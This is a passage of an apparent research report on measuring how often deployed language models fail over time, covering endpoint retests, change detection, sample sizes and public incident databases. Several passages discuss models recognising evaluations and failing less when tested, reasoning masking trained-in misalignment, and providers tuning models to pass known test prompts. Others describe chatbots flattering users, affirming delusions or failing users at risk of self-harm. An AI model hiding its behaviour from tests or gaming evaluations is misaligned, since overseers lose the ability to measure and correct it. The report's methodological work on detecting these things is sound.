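Anyone with access to a model's endpoint can measure its failures without waiting for the developer to publish anything, by sending it the same requests on several dates and counting how often it fails. This method works well for flaws that a written request can trigger, such as giving out a private person's home address, but much less well for the attack on Hugging Face, because that took many agents working together for days.

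### The procedure

The tester writes prompts that could trigger the failure and a rule for what counts as a failure, then chooses a judge, usually another model, to apply the rule. The prompts, rule and judge stay the same for every test. On each test date, the tester sends the prompts to the endpoint and saves every answer, along with the model's exact name, the route (the app, the developer's endpoint or another company's cloud), the system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting. Spreading the requests over several days helps, because an endpoint can behave differently from hour to hour, as it did during Anthropic's misrouting bug.

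On the first date, the tester runs the whole set twice. The model is the same both times, so any difference between the two results is noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale. If a model's true failure rate is 4%, two runs of 1,140 prompts will differ by up to 1.6 percentage points 95% of the time, so a tester could measure 4.8% on one run and 3.2% on the next.

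Testing a model again at later dates can show whether the model has changed and whether the failure has become rarer, but these are separate questions. A provider can move a model to new hardware without affecting the failure, and a failure can seem to become rarer when only the judge has changed. Checking whether the model has changed also takes far less work.

### Has the model changed?

Some endpoints report the token a model chose and the logarithms of the probabilities of the leading candidates. These log probabilities can shift even when the visible answer stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these shifts to detect changes in a model. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of up to 20 candidates.

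The log probabilities a model returns vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares batches collected at two different times. It averages each token's log probability within each batch, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. It then pools the batches, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split produces a difference at least as large. If this rarely happens, the model has probably changed.

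The method was tested on 58 altered versions of each of five small models. These versions were made by further training, removing weights or adding noise. The method could detect a single step of ordinary further training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 overall, against 0.878 for repeatedly giving the model an algebra test.

They then monitored 189 real endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An ordinary 5% threshold would raise over 400 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year, though the strict threshold probably missed smaller ones. Of these, 34 were to models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.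 When they asked some of the providers about earlier cases, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

Most endpoints don't report log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without them in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied for first place. A model gives each token a score *z*, and the software picks each token with probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose *T* is 0.01. If the leading token is ahead by 1, the software picks it every time, and a small change to the model has no visible effect. If it is ahead by only 0.01, the software picks it about 73% of the time. An update that put it 0.01 behind would lower this to 27%, a difference that a few dozen requests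 would reveal. To find border inputs, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that get more than one answer.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that border inputs may have to be found again after each change, because different inputs then produce near-ties. Their system sends the same prompts to every endpoint, turns the answers into lists of numbers, and compares their distribution with an earlier baseline. In controlled tests with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a new version, different serving software or less precise weights at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware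 providers. This is a rare case in which a provider explained a detected change, and the change was not a fix to the model.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a fourth method, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, for catching resellers that substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer pays for. The tester repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the tester can compare the pattern of choices with a stored record from a trusted endpoint.

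| Method | What it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | An endpoint that reports them (23% of those reachable through the gateway OpenRouter) | $0.14 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | Misses changes that don't affect the first token |
| Border inputs | Text answers, after a search that usually takes under 1,500 requests | About 1/30 of the next best method that uses only text | May need a new search after each change |
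| Behavioural fingerprints | Text answers | 800 short requests per check | Slow to notice small changes in settings |
| Stored reference record | Text answers and a trusted endpoint | 250 requests, or $0.003 to $0.048, per check | A new system prompt can look like a new model |

A provider's own labels don't reliably show whether a model has changed. OpenAI has offered a field called "system_fingerprint", meant to identify the set-up that handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 of these fingerprints, collected over two months by sending one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names. The number of different fingerprints per name ranged from 37, for a dated version of GPT-4o, to 223. Another dated version of GPT-4o returned 129, although log-probability tracking had found no change in it between June and December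 2025. The two periods don't overlap, but the most likely explanation is that requests kept landing on differently configured servers that gave nearly the same answers. A tester who treated each new fingerprint as a new model would probably record many changes that hadn't happened.

None of these methods measures whether a model gives out fewer home addresses, but they can show when to run the more expensive test and help date any change it finds.

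### Has the failure become rarer?

Suppose a model fails on 4% of the test prompts in January, and in July its developer says that a repair has halved the rate. To check the claim, a tester needs enough answers on each date to tell 4% from 2%. The standard formula for the number of independent answers per date is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real change from *p*₁ to *p*₂ four times out of five. For rates of 4% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 answers on each date. To detect the change nine times out of ten, the tester would need about 1,520.

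The number grows quickly as failures become rarer or the improvement gets smaller:

| Change in failure rate | Answers needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 80 |
| 4% to 2% | 1,140 |
| 4% to 3% | 5,300 |
| 0.4% to 0.2% | 11,700 |
| 0.04% to 0.02% | 118,000 |

A run of 1,500 answers without a failure would show a rate below 0.2%. Confirming that a rate has halved from 0.4% to 0.2% takes almost eight times as many answers, because a comparison has to allow for chance on both dates. The requests are cheap. At GPT-4.1's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, 1,140 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $7. Writing that many different prompts is harder, and somebody has to check the judge's work.

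Rewording a small set of prompts adds less information than the number of answers suggests, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and found that this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With three times the variance, a tester would need 3,420 answers instead of 1,140, for instance from 570 questions in six wordings each.

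Because the tester chose the prompts to trigger the failure, a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2% is good evidence that the tendency has weakened, but it doesn't show how often users encounter the failure.

### What retests of ChatGPT have found

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early comparison, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same eight tasks at a temperature of 0.1. One task was to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

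The June version of GPT-4 skipped the step-by-step reasoning the prompt asked for and labeled almost every number composite, which was right about half the time. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. This does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. In another task, 67.6% of its final answers changed between the two versions. According to Kaplan, the researchers found that a single version's answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when they asked again, so ordinary variation can't plausibly explain changes this large.

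The June version of GPT-4 was also less willing to answer sensitive questions. A developer that tracked only harmful answers could have reported an improvement, while one that tracked only questions about prime numbers could have reported a sharp decline. But the study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered as separate models, so it doesn't show that a model changed without notice. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2023) came closer to continuous monitoring by putting questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT every month, and some of the questions every day. Chen, Zaharia and Zou report that most of the shifts *ChatLog* found were below 5%.

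A 2026 retest did use the same endpoint name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", on both dates, but OpenAI can point that name to a new model at any time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user in 20-turn conversations that started from 14 prompts about subjects such as vaccines, UFOs and delusions of grandeur. Graders scored each reply for harmful behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. When the researchers tested ChatGPT-5 on two dates two months apart, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed completely. A single comparison with another product could therefore have favoured either one, depending on the month.

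Kirgis and colleagues also compared the endpoint with the ChatGPT website that most people use. GPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the endpoint as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, though the difference was smaller. OpenAI's documentation describes these endpoints as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, so a tester would reasonably expect the two to match. A series of tests that switches from one to the other could show a large improvement that no user experienced.

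### A test that reports its own precision

Most published retests report a change but not the smallest change they could have detected. Kaplan addressed this in October 2026 with a test of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The test measures a model's "disposition", meaning its stable tendencies. It has 30 questions on whether a model would decline resources or access beyond what its task needs, 30 on whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests to see whether it refuses.

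Across 40 model versions, two runs of the same version typically differed by about 3 points on the first set. The test wrongly detected a change in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected with a 5% false alarm rate. It could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points when a model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, but only shifts of 6.5 to 11 points when answers varied more. For harmful requests, which had only 35 questions, the smallest detectable shift was between 11 and 23 points. Adding questions would improve detection far more than using a better judge, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

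Kaplan then trained copies of the models on medical advice, a known share of which was subtly harmful, to see whether the test would detect the damage. At 75% harmful advice, Qwen's answers to the questions about extra resources were only 1.2 points worse than those of a copy trained on good advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30 points worse. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the damage. With reasoning on, the damage became clear only when 90% of the advice was harmful.

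A developer could make a flaw seem almost to disappear by raising a model's default reasoning level, without repairing the flaw. It could then return for a customer who turned reasoning off to save money. Testing with reasoning on and off would catch this. Kaplan's evidence comes from two small models with deliberately induced faults, and the harmful training contained no reasoning, which may be why reasoning hid its effects so well. It is unknown whether the same happens in large commercial models.

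Averaging over many behaviours can also hide a change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven traits moved by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the score for the resource questions fell by about 18 points. In the later experiment, which used new questions, that score fell by 12 points.

### How a series can mislead

A judge model hosted by someone else can change between test dates, just as the tested model can. Suppose a model's true failure rate stays at 2%, but in January the judge also wrongly flags 2% of good answers, so the measured rate is about 4%. If the judge's provider updates it and the mistakes stop, the measured rate in July is 2%, and the model seems to have halved its failures. Testers can avoid this by saving every answer and having one judge mark them all again on the same day. When Kaplan had the same judge mark 600 answers twice, the two verdicts matched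 98.5% of the time.

Even a judge that stays the same makes real improvements look smaller. With error rates like WildGuard's earlier in this report, a true fall of 2 points would be measured as about 1.7. Human judges are imperfect too. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, two research assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other.

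Test prompts can also end up in a model's training data. Developers may collect published prompts from the web, and they receive every prompt that a tester sends to their endpoints. The model may then learn to handle those prompts while still failing on similar ones. This can happen unintentionally, but Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that recognises a tester's prompts and tunes a new model to answer them as the old one did. If this worked, the tester could not detect the change by repeating those prompts.

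A model may recognise a test without having seen the prompt before. Suppose it fails on 4% of real requests but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 10% of test prompts in January and 50% in July, the measured failure rate falls from 3.6% to 2.0%, although the model still fails on 4% of real requests. Kaplan's two judges rated the test questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The most test-like questions didn't drift any less than the others, which is reassuring for these small models but is weak evidence about a model that hides its behaviour on purpose. Kaplan also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Anyone running a series of tests should therefore record how often the model mentions being tested in its reasoning, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning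 it.

A change in how a provider serves a model can also look like a fix. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points between servers running the same unmodified model, which is more than the gap between 4% and 2%. New filters or a longer system prompt could lower the failure rate considerably, but they would contain the failures without repairing the weights. To look for such changes, a tester can test through more than one route and check whether the rate falls on all of them. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss a stronger solution, having secure hardware sign each answer with proof of the weights and settings that produced it. That would need the provider's cooperation and equipment that is expensive to run at scale.

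A series of tests ends when the developer withdraws the model. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, so a monthly tester has time for one or two more rounds, which should run both the old model and its successor on the same prompts. After that, the tester can mark the saved answers again but can't ask the old model anything new. Some series end sooner because of cost. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study.

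### Held-out prompts and a reference model

To detect contamination, a tester can write a large pool of prompts at the start and divide it at random into sets. On each test date, the tester sends the model one repeated set and one new set, which has stayed on the tester's own computer until then. If the failure rate falls on the repeated set but not on the new ones, the model has probably learned the prompts. If it falls on both, the improvement extends beyond the prompts the developer could have seen.

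A held-out set is secret only until its first use, since the developer's servers then have a copy. Quarterly tests with 1,140 prompts each would therefore take 4,560 prompts a year for the held-out sets alone. A language model can write many of them, as one did for *PatchBench*, provided they don't all derive from a few originals. When a series spans two models, the tester should run both on the same new set in the same week, before the successor's developer can train on it. The tester can also publish in advance a cryptographic hash of each set, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the prompts. When the tester later releases the prompts, readers can check that nobody swapped in easier ones.

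A tester can check the rest of the procedure by also testing a reference model that doesn't change. The tester downloads a model with published weights, keeps the software that runs it unchanged, and tests it with the same prompts and judge on every date. The reference model's true failure rate can't change, so if its measured rate shifts by more than chance allows, the judge, the prompts or the tester's own scripts must have changed. The figures for the deployed model are then suspect as well.

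The tester has to run the reference model themselves rather than use a copy on another company's endpoint, because most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were to models hosted that way. The reference model's answers will still vary. Nicholson found some variation even when running Llama on a single machine, with fixed random seeds and one request at a time, so the tester needs as many answers from the reference model as from the deployed one. The reference model should also fail fairly often, perhaps on 5% to 20% of the prompts, because if it never fails, the tester can't use it to detect that the judge has become more lenient.

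The tester can use a second reference to check that the test still detects differences in failure rate. Following Kaplan's approach, the tester could train a copy of the first reference to fail more often by a known amount, and confirm on each date that the measured gap between the two stays the same. If the gap shrinks, the test has become less sensitive, and a finding of "no change" in the deployed model is less reliable.

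Reference models can't reveal problems that arise only when a model's weights change, such as the deployed model learning the test prompts or becoming better at recognising a test. Held-out prompts help with the first problem. To deal with the second, the tester would need prompts that the model can't distinguish from real requests, but Kaplan wrote all the probes specially and had no sample of real questions to compare them with.

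## Estimating failure rates from public incident databases

Incidents from real use avoid the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, list thousands of them. Their counts alone don't give a failure rate, because that requires dividing by how much the models were used, which neither collection records. Both also include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

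### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, relies on volunteers. Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide whether each one qualifies and group reports of the same event into one entry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022.

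A small group of people strongly influences these numbers. The database held 1,460 incidents by about the middle of 2026. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that it had received 5,866 submissions by then, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to read one, though some search actively.

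The OECD monitor is automated. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news. At about the same date it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326.

The monitor's larger total partly reflects double counting. It groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit filed a year after a death can create a second entry for the same death. It also includes articles about general patterns. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained.

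The AI Incident Database had the opposite problem, because a single entry can represent thousands of people. For the same question, it had 12 entries for 2025, six of them about individual people. The estimated number of harmful conversations that year ranged from 10,014 to 110,025, almost all from two entries that described general patterns, one of them based on a statistic OpenAI had published about its users. The estimate for 2024 was two conversations. Recorded harm rose sixfold in a year when measured by entries, and at least five-thousandfold when measured by estimated conversations.

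The two collections also differ in the kinds of incidents they include. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, including 1,143 from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The ratio is about 24 to 1, although the monitor holds only about six times as many incidents overall. The researchers removed duplicates, so some cases that appear in both may count only towards the monitor, but the gap is still large.

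Many entries have nothing to do with language models, and others can't be traced to a particular model. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video (realistic fake footage made with AI) have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. In more than a third of the incidents since 2023, the developer was unknown. If a fraudster uses a fake video and nobody knows which tool made it, the incident can't count towards any model's failure rate.

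### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass. Suppose a chatbot gives out a woman's home address and a stranger uses it to harass her.

1. **Detection.** Somebody has to notice the harm. The woman does, because a stranger keeps coming to her door.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody has to connect the harm to an AI system. The woman may never learn how the man got her address.
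3. **Recording.** Evidence has to exist and survive. The conversation is in the man's account, and he can delete it.
4. **Disclosure.** The evidence has to reach somebody who will report it. The police may find the conversation and never mention it in public.
5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. A story in a small local paper may escape both the volunteers and the news service.
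6. **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definition. An editor might decide that the chatbot's part in the harassment was too minor.

The losses multiply, so if half of all such cases passed each of the six filters, the database would contain one in 64. A change at a single filter can therefore look like a change in AI. If the police started asking every stalker about chatbots, and the share of these cases attributed to AI rose from 50% to 75%, recorded cases would rise by half with no increase in harassment.

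Some incidents are far more likely than others to enter a public database. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media and leads the company to issue a public statement. By contrast, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes may harm thousands without any news coverage. A failure rate based on these databases would therefore measure mostly sudden, newsworthy failures.

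This kind of bias distorts estimates of a trend less than estimates of a level. If the database recorded one case in 64 in both years, the ratio between the years would still be right, and Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods. But the share of cases recorded has probably changed. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI, and that all the reporting worldwide covers a fraction of the harm people experience.

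### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

Public-health agencies face similar difficulties when they track a disease, because patients get test results late, testing varies, and people see a doctor more often when the disease is in the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the agencies' methods to AI incidents and makes three corrections in turn.

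The first correction is for reporting delay. Counts for recent months are always too low because some incidents haven't reached the database yet. The researchers use past incidents to estimate what share normally arrives within one month, two months and so on, then scale up the recent counts. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. If 40% of incidents normally arrive within a month and the database has 20 for last month, the estimate is 50.

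The second correction divides the result by exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held. The third adjusts for media attention by removing the estimated amount by which the number of incidents tends to rise when people search for the topic more often on Google.

Each correction can reverse the apparent trend. The invented figures below assume 40 million conversations in January and 100 million in July, with extra attention in July producing 25% more reports.

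| | January | July | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents recorded so far | 30 | 20 | Down 33% |
| After correcting for delay | 30 | 50 | Up 67% |
| Per million conversations | 0.75 | 0.50 | Down 33% |
| After correcting for attention | 0.75 | 0.40 | Down 47% |

The delay correction is the most reliable of the three, because the database usually records when an incident happened and when somebody reported it. But it assumes that delays stay about the same, and they don't. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often surfaced years later, while the median delay since 2021 is one day. The correction also can't recover incidents that nobody reports.

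Exposure is harder to measure, because most kinds of AI have no equivalent of miles driven. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that people had given eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with older stars given less weight. Between February and September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period. After correcting for exposure, the figure was close to its long-run average, because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk returned to normal or the stars merely grew faster than the incidents. Stars show interest in a program but are a poor measure of how many fake videos people make with it.

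Attention is the hardest to correct for because news coverage leads people to report more incidents, and more incidents also lead to more coverage. Removing all variation associated with attention can therefore remove part of a real increase. In the deepfake data, a rise in searches of one standard deviation was associated with 88% more incidents, but this estimate was statistically uncertain (p = 0.121), so it is a weak basis for a correction.

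### A test on self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where researchers can check the method. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year, with penalties for failing to do so. Because these reports don't depend on journalists, Abraham and colleagues could compare them with the AI Incident Database.

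The database recorded 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. The researchers compared its monthly counts with California's collision reports from January 2019 to February 2025, a period they give as 85 months, although the dates span only 74. The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

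The two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, so one series explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The researchers also shifted the series by up to six months in each direction, in case the news arrived late. The highest correlation, with the database two months behind, was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues next compared the two series by phase. Using the same rules for both, they sorted every month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The phases matched in 15.3% of months. Chance would have produced matches in 9.7%, so kappa, the measure of agreement used earlier for human judges, was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

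That figure makes the database look slightly worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules classify every such month as "no evidenced occurrence". California's series never entered that phase, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months the phases matched 13 times, or one time in three, which is better but still not good enough to base policy on.

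The database also failed to show the largest change in the period. In October 2023 Cruise, then one of the two main operators in California, suspended its driverless cars after one of them reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the average in the AI Incident Database was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the story attracted so much coverage. This suggests that bursts of coverage can systematically bias the record when an accurate count matters most. Abraham and colleagues had assumed they don't, because they are short, and so made no attention correction for self-driving cars.

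The researchers then calculated an incident rate for December 2020 to November 2024, the 48 months for which they had California's mileage. The companies drove 23.4 million miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat, but the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Over four years, that slope would halve the rate from about 2.2 to about 1.1.

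But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the rate had not changed, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless say the result "suggests" that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. The data are consistent with that explanation, but also with a rate that never changed. The test was unlikely to be decisive with only 39 incidents. Even if the rate had halved between the first two years and the last two, with equal mileage in each period, a standard test would have detected the change only about half the time.

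The rate is also weak because it combines miles driven in California with incidents from several places, so the two figures don't cover the same cars. The 75 incidents include a navigation app that sent drivers towards a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, neither of which is a collision. The severity ratings are weak too. None of the 75 incidents has the top rating of "severe", although people died in crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018.

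Abraham and colleagues conclude that no formula can turn the database's counts into a reliable picture, and that experts should interpret them. To demonstrate this, they read the self-driving reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its suspension in 2023. Two of these coincide with shifts in the official collision data. But the researchers already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven, although a failure rate is meant to test whether that is true. As they acknowledge, their approach identifies changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

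The test covers one technology with very few recorded incidents. There are more chatbot incidents, so their monthly counts may be less erratic, but nobody can check this because chatbots have no equivalent of California's collision reports.

### Dividing incidents by usage

The most ambitious attempt to estimate a failure rate for language models comes from the insurance industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the co-authors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company has an interest in showing that AI is insurable, though the report also warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

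The researchers built two indices, each starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series:

- generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database
- a combined OpenAI series, made up of complaints received under EU law, content the company removed or restricted, and reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children
- a combined Anthropic series, made up of banned accounts and reports to the same centre
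- lawsuits involving generative AI, of which there were 173 from 2023 to 2025

The usage index averages the number of people using Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the total tokens that models process, and companies' spending on model access, which has double weight.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Their ratio was 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80% in two years. When Trout and colleagues left out each series in turn, the ratio stayed between 0.112 and 0.309. They also left out every possible pair, and the ratio still fell in 44 of the 45 variants.

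Those 44 results are less independent than they look, because they all reuse the same nine series. In the exception, Trout and colleagues left out both the lawsuits and the AI Incident Database, so only the companies' own disclosures remained, and the incident index rose to 145.8. They attribute the rise to missing data, probably rightly, since most of the company series have no figures for 2023. Anthropic reported no content to the children's centre that year, and other years' figures cannot be expressed as multiples of zero. Even so, the result means that the downward trend depends on news coverage and lawsuits.

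Missing data seem to affect the main index as well. Removing the AI Incident Database raises the incident index from 3.77 to 5.94, but if all four series were complete and counted equally, removing one could raise the average to at most 5.03. The exact size of the 80% fall is therefore not very reliable, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that three yearly points can't establish a trend.

A more basic problem is that the incident index mixes different signals. Account bans can rise just because a company catches more misuse. Some of the lawsuits are copyright claims over training data, which are unrelated to how often a model fails in use. Trout and colleagues argue that counting harms that companies prevented makes their estimate cautious, because it inflates the index. That is true only if prevented harms make up a growing share of the total. If they inflate every year's count by the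 same proportion, the effect cancels out when the index is set to 1 in 2023.

The numerators also can't grow as fast as usage. A 19-fold increase in messages doesn't bring a matching increase in reporters, and courts and volunteer editors have limited capacity too. Even if a model's failure rate stayed the same, usage would grow faster than the number of failures journalists have time to cover, and the ratio would fall. Trout and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and they suspect that this growing under-reporting "heavily dominates" the opposite effect of more public attention. If they are right, their ratio exaggerates the improvement.

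The usage index has its own distortions. Reasoning models can use many times more tokens per answer, and Google now runs a model on every search, so token counts can jump even when people rely on AI no more than before. Dividing incidents by tokens would then make each use look safer.

Only one comparison uses two numbers from the same company. OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%. An 80% fall over two years works out at about 56% a year, more than four times as fast. The 12.5% fall isn't a failure rate either, since OpenAI may have become better at catching violations or changed its rules, and it covers only one year. But the two numbers behind it at least describe the same product.

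### What survives the corrections

Recorded incidents per use of generative AI have clearly fallen. Usage grew about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025, while generative-AI entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled. That difference is too large to be explained by any plausible error in the usage figures.

It is much less certain that failures per use have fallen. The share of incidents recorded would have had to drop to a fifth of its 2023 level to account for all of the 80% fall in the index. That is a large drop in two years, so some real improvement seems more likely than none. But nobody has measured that share, and a drop of one eighth would account for the whole improvement in the OpenAI comparison.

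Even without a failure rate, the databases show that particular kinds of harm have happened and, once duplicates are removed, give a minimum count. They also help identify flaws that need testing. If several reports describe chatbots encouraging self-harm, a tester can write prompts for that failure and measure it directly. The databases can't show whether a developer's latest model fails less often than its predecessor, because the entries often name no model and the counts are too small.

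### A rate built on company figures

Mengesha and colleagues show that researchers can estimate much more when a developer publishes even a little about how its model is used. They asked how often a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm in conversations where American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of that year, so this is about 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI also published charts of how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers used these charts to estimate a failure rate of 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They assumed that other companies' chatbots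 had similar users and failed equally often.

The estimates were about 2.4 million failures in 4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million failures in 12 million conversations in 2025. The failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, while the number of failures rose by about 70%. To allow for error, the researchers ran a simulation in which the failure counts could be wrong by a factor of two and the conversation counts by a factor of 1.5. The number of conversations rose and the failure rate fell in 58.6% of the runs. In 31.6%, a trend was too close to flat to classify, and in 9.8% the failure rate rose.

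The whole fall comes from the three estimated rates for OpenAI's models. The 2024 result is 60% because the researchers assumed that rate for every month. The number of users affects only how much weight each period of 2025 gets. The calculation therefore mostly restates OpenAI's own tests, which used conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty, and extends the results to companies that had published nothing comparable. It is still more informative than the incident databases, which contained only a handful of relevant cases. Most of the estimated 4 million failures presumably led to no recorded harm, so a database can't count them.

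### What developers would have to publish

California gets competing self-driving car companies to disclose their mileage, so an outsider can at least calculate a failure rate. The equivalent for language models would need several figures, published regularly with the same definitions each time.

| Figure | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Conversations per month, for each model version and product | Matching an incident to the use of the model that caused it |
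| Hours of agent work, and the number of actions with each kind of tool | Rates for failures that need a tool, such as breaking into a website |
| Conversations in which a given failure could have happened | A rate that harmless small talk doesn't dilute |
| Failures in a random sample of those conversations, with the rule and the judge's error rate | A failure rate that doesn't depend on journalists |
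| Results from the old and new detection systems on the same sample | Separating more misuse from better detection |
| The same rates by age group, country and length of conversation | Finding a group for whom failures are becoming more common |

Outsiders most need to know the number of relevant conversations, but that is also the hardest figure for them to estimate. A company's total weekly users are a poor guide to it, because one product may attract mainly programmers and another lonely teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, and that companion chatbots, which have far fewer users than ChatGPT, are popular with them. Estimates would therefore need separate figures for teenagers.

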